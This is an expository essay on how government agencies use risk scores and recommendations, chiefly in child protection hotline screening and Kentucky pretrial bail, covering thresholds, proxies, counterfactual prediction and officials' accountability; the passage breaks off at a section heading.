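# Prediction, recommendation and decision in government algorithms, and the integrity of the officials who use them

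## Inference, prediction, recommendation and decision

Public agencies in many countries use algorithms in dealing with individuals. A welfare office may use one to select claims for a fraud check, and a court may consult one before releasing a defendant to await trial. Some of these systems give each person a risk score. Others also tell the official what to do, and a few act without an official. The law, or the agency's own policy, usually reserves the final decision for a human. Whether that person still decides anything depends a good deal on what the software has produced, and people debating these systems often fail to distinguish between prediction, recommendation and decision.

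### One report of neglect

In an invented case, a teacher calls a county child protection hotline on a Monday afternoon about a seven-year-old boy who has come to school hungry for two weeks and says he puts himself to bed. A hotline worker types up the call. The next morning, a team of social workers, under a supervisor, must either send an investigator to the home ("screen in") or close the report without an investigation ("screen out"). This procedure follows a real one described in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), in a US county where teams of about five meet every weekday morning and screen in roughly 30 percent of reports. *Sibyl* (2021), which draws on visits to a Colorado county, reports that teams spend five to ten minutes on each case.

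Before the team meets, software searches the county's records and reports on the screen that there were two earlier reports on this household. This is an *inference*, a conclusion from data about what is or was the case. It is already true or false. It is false if the earlier reports concerned the previous tenants, or another boy with the same name and a birth date one digit off. A worker can check by opening the two files, and the people who keep the records and wrote the matching rule can answer for any mistake. Even a correct match shows only that the hotline received two earlier calls, which doesn't establish that anybody neglected the boy.

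The number 17 next to the line is a *risk score*, a prediction on a scale that staff can read at a glance, here from 1 to 20. A *prediction* is an estimate of how likely a future event is, and in the county that Grimon and Mills studied the event was the child's removal from home into foster care within two years. Suppose that a 17 stands for a 25 percent chance. The prediction is wrong if far more or far fewer than a quarter of all the children who score 17 are removed within two years. Nobody can tell this from the boy's case alone, since three in four such children should still be at home, and the supervisor has no means of checking it when the score appears. The developers can answer for the prediction's accuracy, along with whoever in the agency tested the model before switching it on.

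Removal is also a *proxy*, a recorded event that a model predicts in place of what the agency cares about, which here is harm to the boy. Much harm is never recorded in the agency's files. According to Grimon and Mills, the developers chose foster care because it is one of the firmer signs of severe concern in an agency's own data, even though staff have some say over who is placed there. The 17 is therefore partly a forecast of what the agency will do.

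The screen shows the word "Investigate" under the score, as it does for every score above a *threshold*, the point past which the agency treats a case differently. This is a *recommendation*, an output about what the official should do rather than what is likely to happen, and a count of later removals cannot by itself show that it was right. It is a bad recommendation if a visit would do the boy no good, or if managers set the threshold without regard to the harm an unnecessary visit does to a family. Those managers should answer for it, though finding them may take some work. US courts use a pretrial score called the Public Safety Assessment together with a widely circulated table that turns scores into release conditions. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) say it is unclear how the table's thresholds were chosen.

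Not every agency takes this step. The tool in Grimon and Mills's trial displayed a score and left the choice to the team. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses a similar model, wrote guidelines that strongly encourage an investigation for the highest scores, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020).

The supervisor reads the call notes, asks whether anyone knows the family and signs the form to screen in. That signature is the *final decision*, the act that changes a person's legal or practical position and for which an office answers. An investigator will now visit the mother, who may not have known that anyone had reported her. Investigators can recommend services or, in extreme situations, remove a child. A decision can be unlawful or rest on bad reasons, but it can't be true or false, as the earlier line about the household could. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation,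 and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) write that the child welfare system in the United States must respond wherever there is significant suspicion that a child is in present or impending danger. If the teacher's account falls short of that, screening in was wrong, even if the county takes the boy into care a year later for some other reason. Likewise, a visit may have been right even if the investigator finds a full fridge and a mother just out of hospital. Both the supervisor and the agency answer for the decision.

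### Two established classifications

Engineers made similar distinctions long before counties bought risk models. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work that a machine can take over from a person into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so a system might gather data with no human help and still leave the choice entirely to its operator. They argued that the division matters because automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them.

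The European Union's 2024 AI Act instead lists outputs, defining an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain the four words. A prediction is an estimate of an unknown value from known ones. Content is new material, such as text or images, and would include a machine-written summary of the boy's file. Recommendations are suggestions for action, including potential decisions that a human will evaluate. A decision is a conclusion or choice by the system, in a process that reaches its outcome without human intervention. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

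| Step in the neglect case | Function in Parasuraman and colleagues | Output under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Software retrieves the county's files | Acquiring information | None, if it only filters records |
| "Two earlier reports on this household" | Analysing information | Prediction, if the match is an estimate |
| Score of 17 | Analysing information | Prediction |
| "Investigate" | Selecting an action | Recommendation |
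| Supervisor signs | Selecting an action (a person does it) | None, because a person decides |
| Investigator visits | Carrying out the action (a person does it) | None |

Neither scheme distinguishes the earlier reports from the score. The engineers class both as analysis, and the Commission can class both as estimates of an unknown value. The difference matters a great deal to the social worker, who can check the match by opening a file but has no available way to check the 17. The Act's wording also makes the distinction harder to draw, because it uses "infer" both for the whole process by which a system arrives at any output and for building the model.

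The two schemes distinguish recommendations from decisions differently. Parasuraman and colleagues put both under selecting an action and vary how much of the selecting the machine does. Under the Commission's guidelines, the difference is human evaluation, so recommendations become decisions once a system applies them automatically. For public agencies, this is the most useful point in the guidelines, because it makes the status of an output depend on what happens next and not on the wording on the screen. But if a supervisor signs every "Investigate" within seconds, the software is still only recommending under the Commission's definitions, even though every recommendation takes effect. A sliding scale describes this case better, since one can at least say that the machine does nearly all of the selecting.

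In its guidelines, the Commission writes that predictions require the least human involvement of the four outputs. That may be true of producing them, but people have to do a great deal before a prediction has any effect on the boy, because somebody must still work out what a score of 17 is a reason to do. It is also unclear which tools the list covers. The Commission excludes from the definition some systems that improve or approximate long-established methods, and gives linear and logistic regression as examples. The tool in Grimon and Mills's trial was a form of logistic regression, but it is hard to tell from the text how far the exclusion reaches. A family with a score of 17 would be in the same position whether or not the definition covered the tool.

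### Umbrellas and rain dances

An accurate prediction can lead to a wrong decision. The standard illustration comes from Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), economists who wanted governments to use prediction more. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, they imagine one policymaker who faces a drought and must decide whether to invest in a rain dance, and another who sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work. Knowing the chance of rain is enough to decide about the umbrella, but it is no use in deciding about the rain dance, which depends on whether dancing causes rain.

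They express the contrast as a derivative. Let X₀ be the action, Y the outcome and π(X₀, Y) the payoff, meaning how much a given action is worth when a given outcome occurs. Then

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ (Y) + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct value of the action. Its size depends on Y, so the policymaker needs a prediction of Y. The factor ∂Y/∂X₀ is the effect of the action on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal evidence. Taking an umbrella does not change the weather, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and the decision requires only a prediction of the weather. For a rain dance, ∂π/∂X₀ is zero because the dance has no direct value, so its value depends entirely on whether it brings rain.

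The formula takes the payoff function as known, which is harmless for umbrellas but much less so for their main example, hip and knee replacements. Patients take months to benefit from these operations, so those who die within the year get little but pain. Using insurance claims from before surgery, Kleinberg and colleagues predicted deaths among older Americans in the one to twelve months after the operation. Of the riskiest 1 percent, about half died (56 percent according to the article's text, 43.5 percent according to its table), which is an impressive prediction. They then simulated giving the operations of the riskiest tenth to other eligible patients. The swap would avert 10,512 futile operations, but it would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died. That may well be a good trade, but someone has to judge how much the longer pain of those 38,533 people matters,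 and the forecast doesn't settle that.

A visit to the boy's home is even less like taking an umbrella, because the visit is meant to change what happens to him. Past records show how often children left home under the decisions officials made at the time, but the supervisor needs to know what is likely to happen if the team sends an investigator and if it does not. Coston and colleagues, who work on this kind of screening, explain how this difference can mislead. Suppose that families with a certain pattern of trouble used to do well after an investigator visited and arranged help. Their records show few bad outcomes, so the model gives the next such family a low score. The team then screens that family out, and it does not get the help that earlier families received.

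The opposite error can also occur. If a high score prompts a visit, and a visit makes removal more likely whatever the state of the home, the removal will seem to confirm the score. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* argues similarly that a medical model can do harm through the treatment decisions based on it while still appearing accurate. Its formal results cover a deliberately simple setting, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

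Ranking families by risk can lead to a different decision from ranking them by how much a visit would help. In an invented example, a county has one investigator free and two families to consider. Family A has a 40 percent chance of serious harm to a child without a visit and 38 percent with one. For family B the figures are 20 percent and 8 percent. Y(0) is harm without a visit, Y(1) is harm with one, and X is what the records contain. If the county ranks families by E[Y(0) | X], the expected harm without a visit, the investigator goes to A. If it ranks them by E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X], the expected reduction in harm, the investigator goes to B and the expected reduction is six times as large. The two rules lead to different choices even though every probability in the example is correct. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, contrast these two kinds of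 rule and argue that agencies should choose between them openly, on the basis of values and priorities, whereas at present they often adopt one without noticing when they take on a tool that somebody else developed.

There are reasons to target risk rather than benefit. Helping the worst-off first is a respectable aim, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and effects are harder to estimate than risks because nobody observes the same family both with and without a visit. In child protection, the law may decide the matter anyway, since an agency with a duty to respond to danger cannot ignore family A just because visits seldom help such families. If visits do so little for family A, the county probably needs to offer a better kind of help, which no ranking can provide.

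*Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) states the general rule that even calibrated probabilities, which match the frequencies people later observe, do not prescribe an action until someone has specified the costs, the constraints and the available interventions. In hotline screening, the costs are painful to compare. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) weighs the burden that an investigation places on a family against the possibility that a child dies because nobody investigated. Even keen advocates of prediction accept that predictions are not enough. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues report that machine predictions could reduce every category of crime, but conclude that realising their value requires clarity about payoffs and about how predictions connect to decisions.

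Some evidence suggests that the gap matters in practice. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, and an observational study of Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System that suggested weak effects on pupils or none. The two programmes differ in nearly everything, including the age of the students, so comparing them cannot show what went right in Georgia, but the contrast does make it hard to believe that flagging a student is enough. In Grimon and Mills's trial, children's hospital admissions for injury fell by 21 percent when teams could consult the score, although the teams did not investigate high scorers more often. One explanation Grimon and Mills offer is that workers looked for families where a visit would make a difference, something the model was not trained to predict.

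### The official who signs

The supervisor and the team are *front-line officials*, public employees who apply policy to individuals. Researchers call them street-level bureaucrats, a term from the political scientist Michael Lipsky that also covers teachers, judges and police officers. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, adopt Lipsky's definition of discretion as the ability to use one's own judgement in carrying out policy where problems are complex and uncertain. For legal purposes, discretion is the permission that law and policy give an official to choose between outcomes. A social worker with seven minutes for a case may have wide discretion in this legal sense but little ability to use it.

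*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) traces the present disputes to an "essential paradox" that Lipsky saw in this work. Officials must treat everyone alike by following rules, but they must also respond to each person's circumstances, and more of one means less of the other. If the team screened in a family with the same score and a similar allegation last week, consistency favours a visit. But one of the workers may know that the boy's grandmother moved in on Saturday, which is not yet recorded in any database. People fear discretion because it lets unelected officials act on their prejudices, but they also want it because public policies have vague and conflicting goals that someone has to reconcile in each case. Green describes the promise of consistency as part of the appeal of algorithms to governments.

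If the supervisor screens the boy out despite the word "Investigate", that is an *override*, a departure from the system's recommendation. Following the recommendation can also be a mistake. Suppose the file shows that the earlier reports concerned the previous tenants, but the supervisor signs anyway because 17 is a high score. This is *automation bias*, which means following a machine's output when other available evidence should have led the person to depart from it. Or the supervisor may follow "Investigate" for families on an estate with a bad name and ignore it for families who seem respectable. Researchers call this *selective adherence*, following the output when it agrees with one's own view or stereotype and ignoring it otherwise. On paper, a signature given in either way looks the same as one given after careful thought. UK law, with similar wording elsewhere, therefore has a test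 of *meaningful human involvement*, which depends on whether a person really took part in the decision.

Officials must also be able to justify their use of power by the mandate of their office, a duty known as *office accountability*. If the mother asks why an investigator came, "your son scored 17" is an adequate answer only if the supervisor can explain what the number has to do with the boy's safety. *Integrity* means acting for reasons that the office allows and that the official understands and can defend. A supervisor who sends an investigator because a hungry seven-year-old says he puts himself to bed acts with integrity, but one who does so only because the screen read "Investigate" probably does not.

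## How records become a score and a score becomes a recommendation

In the neglect case, the screen showed a score of 17 and the word "Investigate" before anyone on the team had spoken. Statisticians had fitted a model to old case files to produce the score, and someone else, with authority over the hotline, had chosen the cutoff at which a score produces a recommendation. The two jobs are easiest to tell apart in Douglas County, Colorado, where the developers published a detailed account of how they built the model and the county did not set a cutoff.

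### From case files to a number between 1 and 20

Douglas County is a wealthy, fast-growing suburb of Denver. In 2017 its human services department asked researchers at Auckland University of Technology whether the records it already held could help staff choose which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The county began using the resulting tool, the Douglas County Decision Aide, in February 2019. Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019) explain how they built it in *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*.

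They began with 221,519 rows of data from the greater Denver area and one other county. Each row stood for one child on one report, so a report that named three siblings produced three rows. For each row they computed 501 predictors, which were facts about the people on the report as the records stood that day, and then dropped the 41 that concerned race. Of the remaining 460, 218 described the family's use of public benefits, such as how long a parent had been in a programme. Another 155 described earlier contact with child welfare or juvenile justice, including the number of days since the last report and whether a parent had been in care as a child. Most of the rest were ages, genders and open cases. Only 26 concerned the report itself, and those were mainly counts of the people on it and their roles. The teacher's account of a boy who comes to school hungry and puts himself to bed would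 not affect the score.

The county also had to connect records to the right people. Its systems linked two records only if the first name, last name, social security number and date of birth all matched. Callers often don't know a date of birth, and the model then uses only part of the family's history.

For each row the researchers also noted whether the agency removed the child from home within 24 months. They then looked for a formula that would have predicted those removals. They used a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts and converts the total into a probability:

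log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₆₀x₄₆₀

Here p is the chance of removal, each x is a predictor and each b is its weight. In an example with invented weights, the starting value is −3.5, which corresponds to a chance of about 3 percent. Two recent reports add 0.9 and the mother's own time in foster care adds 0.8, which brings the total to −1.8 and the chance to about 14 percent.

With 460 weights to choose, an ordinary regression will also fit accidents in the old files that won't recur in new ones. The *lasso* guards against this. It picks the weights that make the following sum as small as possible:

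(error on past cases) + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |b₄₆₀|)

The second part is a penalty on the size of the weights, multiplied by a rate λ that the researchers tune. A predictor that doesn't reduce the error enough to offset its penalty gets a weight of exactly zero and drops out of the formula. When two predictors contain similar information, the lasso often keeps one and discards the other, so a nonzero weight isn't evidence that the predictor causes removals. Vaithianathan and colleagues fitted the model on about 70 percent of the rows and tested it on the rest. A method that combines hundreds of small decision trees predicted better, but they preferred the lasso because it was easier to run and interpret.

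In the last step, the researchers turned probabilities into scores by ranking the predicted probabilities for the whole Denver area and dividing the ranking into twenty equal bands. A score of 20 means the riskiest twentieth and a 1 means the least risky, so a 10 doesn't mean a 50 percent chance, or half the risk of a 20. Douglas County's families are at lower risk than those in the rest of the area, so its teams see more low scores than high ones. Each report gets the highest score of any child named on it, so a team discussing a seven-year-old may be looking at his baby sister's score.

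Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) report in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* that children with scores below 9 had a less than 5 percent chance of removal within 24 months, while children with a score of 20 had a 35 percent chance. The screen showed the score on a dial, beside a chart of the removal rate at every score, but gave no recommendation. The county's trainers told staff that they could still investigate low-scoring cases and close high-scoring ones.

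### What a score of 20 leaves out

Removal is a proxy for harm here too, and Vaithianathan and colleagues also tested the score against severe, near-fatal and fatal incidents. They found 432 children who had suffered such an incident more than 60 days after an earlier report. About 27 percent of them had scored 19 or 20 on an earlier report of this kind. If the score were unrelated to harm, the figure would be closer to 10 percent, though not exactly 10, because the researchers used each child's highest earlier score and children with many reports had more chances to score high. The score therefore carries some information about serious harm, but it missed most of these cases, since nearly three quarters of the children had never scored above 18.

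The proxy may also work better for some children than for others. At any given score, Black and Hispanic children in the Denver data were about as likely as other children to be in care within 24 months, which is what developers usually mean by a well-calibrated tool. But a calibration check on removals alone would not have shown a gap in fatal and near-fatal incidents. Among all children, those who scored 17 or more were 3.9 times as likely as the rest to suffer one. The figure was 5.6 for Hispanic children and 1.4 for Black children, and the margin of error for Black children was wide enough to include no relationship. The numbers are small and the gap could be chance, but the developers thought it serious enough to recommend warning call screeners about it.

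Agencies record outcomes only where somebody has looked. The target was "removal or placement within 24 months if screened in", so it covers only reports that were passed on for investigation. When a team screens out a report, no investigator enters the home, and the child's file stays blank unless someone calls again. A blank file may mean that the home is safe or that nobody checked. The predictors have a similar gap. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) point out in *Against Predictive Optimization* that Allegheny County's tool draws on records of public services and so leaves out better-off people who pay for private ones. Nearly half of Douglas County's predictors concern public benefits, but the county's poverty rate is 3.7 percent, so the model must have little data on many of its families.

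Even a complete record contains only the information its fields allow. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter from a textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes an assessor filling in a form that determined how much home care a disabled person would get. In the field for foot problems, the assessor entered "none" because the person was an amputee.

People can also misread the number. The 35 percent describes children with a score of 20 as a group, but a supervisor may know something that sets one child apart, such as that all the earlier reports concerned a stepfather who has since moved to another state. For that child, 35 percent is the wrong figure. Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare payments made a related mistake when it treated a person's average income over a year as the amount earned in each fortnight.

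### From 35 percent to "Investigate"

Suppose that Douglas County now wants the screen to give advice. It needs a threshold, and there is a standard way to derive one. Let p be the probability that a child is in danger. Let C_fp be the cost of a false positive, here a needless investigation, and C_fn the cost of a false negative, a child in danger whom nobody visits. If the team investigates, it makes a mistake only when the child was safe, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp. If the team closes the report, it makes a mistake only when the child was in danger, so the expected cost is p × C_fn. Investigating is the cheaper option when

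(1 − p) × C_fp < p × C_fn

and rearranging gives

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. The table applies the rule to Douglas County's figures, for now treating removal as if it were danger. The ratios are illustrative, and neither the county nor its developers proposed them.

| A missed case, compared with a needless investigation | Threshold | Scores that would read "Investigate" |
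|---|---|---|
| 10 times as bad | 9 percent | 20, and others down to some score of 9 or more |
| Twice as bad | 33 percent | 20, which only just clears it |
| Equally bad | 50 percent | None |

A family with a score of 20 gets a visit in the first two rows but not in the third, although the prediction is the same in every row. Statisticians have no special authority on which row the county should use, but they may end up choosing one if nobody else does.

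The rule also works backwards. Any threshold p implies that missing a child at risk is (1 − p) / p times as bad as a needless investigation, whether or not the person who set it had a ratio in mind. A manager who sets the threshold at 5 percent because it seems cautious is treating one missed child as equal to 19 needless investigations. Some people would think 19 far too low, and others would think it too high because of the harm to the families investigated, but the manager should at least know that they are making this choice.

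When Vaithianathan and colleagues scored the county's old reports after the fact, they found that teams had investigated 46 percent of the children who would have scored 1, and that only 0.3 percent of those children entered care within two years. Under the formula, that practice implies that a missed case is more than 300 times as bad as a needless visit. The developers call the proportion investigated excessive. Perhaps it was, but the teams had read the allegations, which the model did not use. A child with no history and a fresh burn may well score 1, and the low score would not make a visit excessive. It is more troubling that teams had closed over 40 percent of the reports with a score of 20, and that 27 percent of those children were reported again and went into care within two years.

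### High risk and useful visits

The threshold rule contains an assumption that is easy to miss, which is that a visit to a child in danger prevents the harm. Suppose instead that it prevents only a share of it, e. The team should then investigate when

p > C_fp / (C_fp + e × C_fn)

For the county that regards a missed case as ten times as bad as a needless visit, the threshold is 9 percent if visits prevent all the harm, as before. It rises to 17 percent if they prevent half the harm and to 50 percent if they prevent a tenth, when even a score of 20 doesn't justify a visit. The families' risks and the county's weighting of the two errors stay the same throughout, and only the usefulness of the visit changes. Douglas County's model doesn't estimate how much harm a visit prevents.

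It doesn't quite contain p either. p is the chance that a child will come to harm if nobody visits, but the model was trained to predict removal if the team does screen the report in. A *counterfactual prediction* estimates what would happen under a course of action that the agency may not take. To make one for closed reports, researchers have to find similar families whom nobody visited. Old files contain plenty of unvisited families, but teams chose whom to visit partly from the allegations, which the 460 predictors leave out. Two families may look identical in the data even though one caller described an untidy kitchen and the other a child locked in a shed, and only the second family got a visit. Anyone who compares the two using only the data could easily conclude that visits are followed by harm.

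Coston and colleagues warned that the opposite error can also occur, when past help makes people look safe. Wang and colleagues cite a hospital model that ranked patients with asthma as less likely to return, because doctors tended to send them to intensive care, where they got better treatment.

Researchers have methods for estimating effects rather than risks, but these require either an experiment or strong assumptions about why some people got help and others did not. An experiment on removals would take at least two years to produce a result, and that result might not hold in another county.

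### A general argument against such tools

Wang and colleagues argue that a better contractor could not fix these faults. They define *predictive optimisation* as using machine learning to predict an individual's future and then making decisions about that individual based on the prediction. They found 47 possible examples in 387 reports, papers and web pages, and examined eight closely, including Allegheny County's child welfare tool. They conclude that people should presume such systems illegitimate until the developers show otherwise.

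Wang and colleagues combine seven objections. Two are the gap between prediction and useful intervention, and the proxy problem. The other five concern what happens after an agency buys the tool. A model trained in one place may fail in another. It may also be much less accurate than its buyers believe, and they cite a tool for predicting sepsis from the health software company Epic. Accuracy for such tools is usually measured as the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83, but outside researchers later found 0.63, when hundreds of hospitals already had the tool. The remaining objections are that errors can fall more heavily on one group than another, that people have trouble contesting a score nobody can explain to them, and that some people learn to game the score.

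Wang and colleagues claim that repairing these faults destroys what made the tool attractive. Agencies want something quick and cheap that works from data they already hold. Learning whether visits help means collecting new data for years, and a real right of appeal means paying staff to hear the appeals. Wang and colleagues suspect that an agency that did all of this properly would have little left of the savings.

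Wang and colleagues also imagine a state called West Dakota, where the government replaces the minimum driving age with a model that predicts each teenager's risk of an accident. Accidents fall at first. But wealth and neighbourhood turn out to be strong predictors, so families who can afford it move house to improve their children's scores, and a teenager who fails cannot find out why. Most readers will think this a terrible way to hand out licences. Wang and colleagues say that bail and child welfare tools seem more reasonable only because people are used to them.

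Defenders can reply that a county without a model still has to choose which homes to visit. Five social workers who decide in ten minutes whether a boy is in danger are also making a prediction. They work from the same incomplete files as a model, and they seldom learn what happened to the children whose reports they closed. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, that hand-written rules are often crude, and that agencies rarely test them. A model at least has a stated target that outsiders can check. Without a score, nobody in Douglas County would have known about the closed reports that scored 20. In Grimon and Mills's trial, injuries to children fell when teams could see a score.

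This reply answers the complaints about accuracy well, because they concern whether the model does better than the people. Even there, the right comparison may be with a simpler formula. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that a formula using two facts about a defendant predicted reoffending almost as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool with access to 137. The reply answers the other complaints much less well. A more accurate ranking can't replace a team's ability to ask whether a visit would help this particular mother, or her ability to dispute a reason that a supervisor gives her. The reply also doesn't weaken the demand that developers carry the burden of proof, since it depends on evidence that the tool beats existing practice.

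Wang and colleagues write that a system may give its score to a person who treats it as one factor among several, and that their criticisms apply more strongly the closer a system comes to deciding by prediction alone. Douglas County was some way from that, because the team reached its own view before looking at the score. Setting a score threshold and telling the team what to do when a case crossed it would have brought the county closer, without any change to the model.

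### Bands, quotas, grids and defaults

The cost formula is the textbook way to turn a score into advice, but agencies often use other methods. One is to replace the number with a band, such as green, amber or red. Kentucky's courts used a pretrial checklist that gave defendants between 0 and 24 points, but judges were told only whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 and above). Bands are easy to understand, but they hide small differences inside a band and exaggerate those at its edge. A defendant with 5 points is labelled "low" and one with 6 "moderate", though their scores are nearly the same. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that being labelled "low" rather than "moderate" at that cutoff raised a defendant's chance of release without money bail by about 10 percentage points. Both groups had the same official recommendation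 at the time, so the label alone seems to have influenced judges.

Bands make treatment more consistent, but the textbook chapter on legitimacy warns that consistency alone does not justify a rule. It gives the example of a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes. The coach may apply the rule perfectly every time and still have no reason for it. A cutoff between amber and red has the same defect if somebody chose it because it was a round number.

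Sometimes the number of staff sets the threshold. If a county can investigate ten homes a day, it can take the ten highest scores, and whether a home that scores 17 gets a visit will depend on the other cases that came in that morning. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) ask what an agency in this position should spend its money on. They measure success by the share of the neediest people the agency reaches. Suppose the agency wants to find the neediest fifth of the population, has the staff to screen a fifth, and uses a score that explains a quarter of the variation in need. Their formula, which assumes bell-shaped distributions, implies that the agency will find about 44 percent of the neediest fifth. A better model that explained 45 percent of the variation would raise that share to about 54 percent. Keeping the old model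 and hiring enough staff to screen two fifths of the population would raise it to about 69 percent.

Extra staff cost money too, so this doesn't mean that agencies should always hire. But Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found a similar pattern in records on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers, and they conclude that better prediction matters most when a score explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. Most systems in use are in between. They treat a false positive as harmless in their calculation, which is reasonable when the agency is offering help finding work. That would be a bad assumption for a hotline, where screening twice as many families means sending investigators to many more homes where nothing is wrong.

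The Public Safety Assessment, a US pretrial tool, adds up points for nine facts about a defendant and the case to produce separate scores for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest. Officials then look up the two scores on a grid, where each cell lists the recommended conditions of release for that combination. Unlike a single threshold, the grid lets its designers recommend different conditions for a defendant who is likely to miss court and one who is likely to be arrested again. Each recommendation also depends on how the designers weighed the harms of restricting defendants against the harms of releasing them, and a judge who sees only the cell cannot tell how they did so.

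Thresholds of this kind work poorly in places unlike those they were designed for. Wang and colleagues report that the Public Safety Assessment's developers used 1.5 million cases from about 300 places, and that in some of the places that adopted it, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those cases. The same score therefore meant a much lower risk there, and the thresholds led courts to detain too many people. Even an agency that agrees completely with the designers about how bad each kind of error is would need to adjust the thresholds.

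Allegheny County's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) describes its tool, in use since August 2016, as a way to improve call screening. The tool makes investigation the default for the highest scores. This is still a recommendation, because staff can depart from the default. But the visit goes ahead unless somebody stops it, which puts considerable pressure on a team with a few minutes per case to accept the default.

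Douglas County also encouraged teams to follow the score, though more mildly. Vaithianathan and colleagues mention a plan for a manager and an administrator to review high-scoring reports whenever a team wanted to close them. Investigations of children with low scores would be reviewed only occasionally, and afterwards. The screen still gave no advice, but a team that wanted to close a report with a score of 19 would have to justify the decision to a superior that day, while a team that wanted to investigate one with a score of 2 would not.

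### Bail in Kentucky

Agencies usually introduce a score and a recommendation together, which makes it hard to measure what the recommendation adds. If judges release more people afterwards, they may have learned something about the defendants from the score, or they may be following the recommendation. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found a case where the recommendation was introduced after the score.

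Kentucky judges set bail over the phone in a few minutes, after a court officer described the case. From March 2011 the officer could tell the judge whether the checklist put the defendant's risk at low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how the score was calculated. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

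The legislature's threshold was a bold policy choice. About 90 percent of cases fell into the two lower bands, but judges had been releasing only about 32 percent of defendants without money bail. According to Albright, recommending release for scores below 4 would have matched existing practice, but the law set the threshold at 14.

Albright's simplest comparison is between cases with the new recommendation and cases without it. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 percent, for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, and did not rise in the same way for high-risk defendants. A narrower comparison includes only defendants with risk scores close to the line between 13 and 14. Before the law, defendants just below the line were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it, partly because the judge heard "moderate" instead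 of "high". After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is Albright's first estimate of the recommendation's effect, and it is large compared with the 16 percent of defendants just above the line who avoided money bail.

The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the increase might have come from judges who were hearing the prediction for the first time. To check, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Any change in the gap at that line after the law should reflect judges paying more attention to labels. The gap grew only from 7.9 to 9.9 points, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases. Allowing for the other cases lowers the estimated effect of the recommendation to between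 4.6 and 6.2 points, or an increase of 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the line. Albright also looked at people facing minor charges with no risk factors. Judges could already see that these defendants were low risk, but their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 points, from 66 percent.

Albright's explanation for the change is that the recommendation gave judges *reputational cover*. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but when a judge sets bail that a harmless person cannot pay, nobody finds out that the person was harmless. Judges therefore have a reason to be harsher than they would otherwise think right. Once the legislature has recommended release, however, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature" (Albright, quoted in McKay 2025, *Who decides?*). In the threshold formula, the recommendation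 did not change p but made a false negative less damaging to the judge, which raised the level of risk at which money bail seemed worthwhile.

The study is convincing that the recommendation itself had an effect, but less convincing about why. Court records don't show what judges were afraid of. The advice came in a statute, and some judges may have followed it because they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes. Others may have found it easier to agree than to give even a short reason for disagreeing. A software supplier's suggestion, without a law behind it, might have influenced them less.

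*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* offers some support for the explanation about blame. Judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and went back to normal soon afterwards. If judges fear blame, they should find this advice especially hard to ignore before a vote, because releasing the defendant would mean going against a written warning. However, judges may just grow harsher when voters are watching, with or without an algorithm.

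A county that adds "Investigate" to its hotline screen should expect a similar effect. In Kentucky, the advice changed what judges did even though it went against their fear of a visible mistake. At a hotline, that fear would favor following the advice, because newspapers may cover a death after a closed report but almost never cover a needless visit to a frightened mother.

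## How child protection workers read risk scores

Douglas County showed its teams a risk score without any advice, so they had to decide for themselves how to act on it. Researchers have since recorded those teams' discussions, and others have compared decisions made with and without a score elsewhere. In some places a high score almost never changed a decision, while in others it led to more investigations or foster care placements. Most of the models were very similar, so the results probably differed because of when staff saw the score and how much effort it took to disregard it.

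### A score that arrives last

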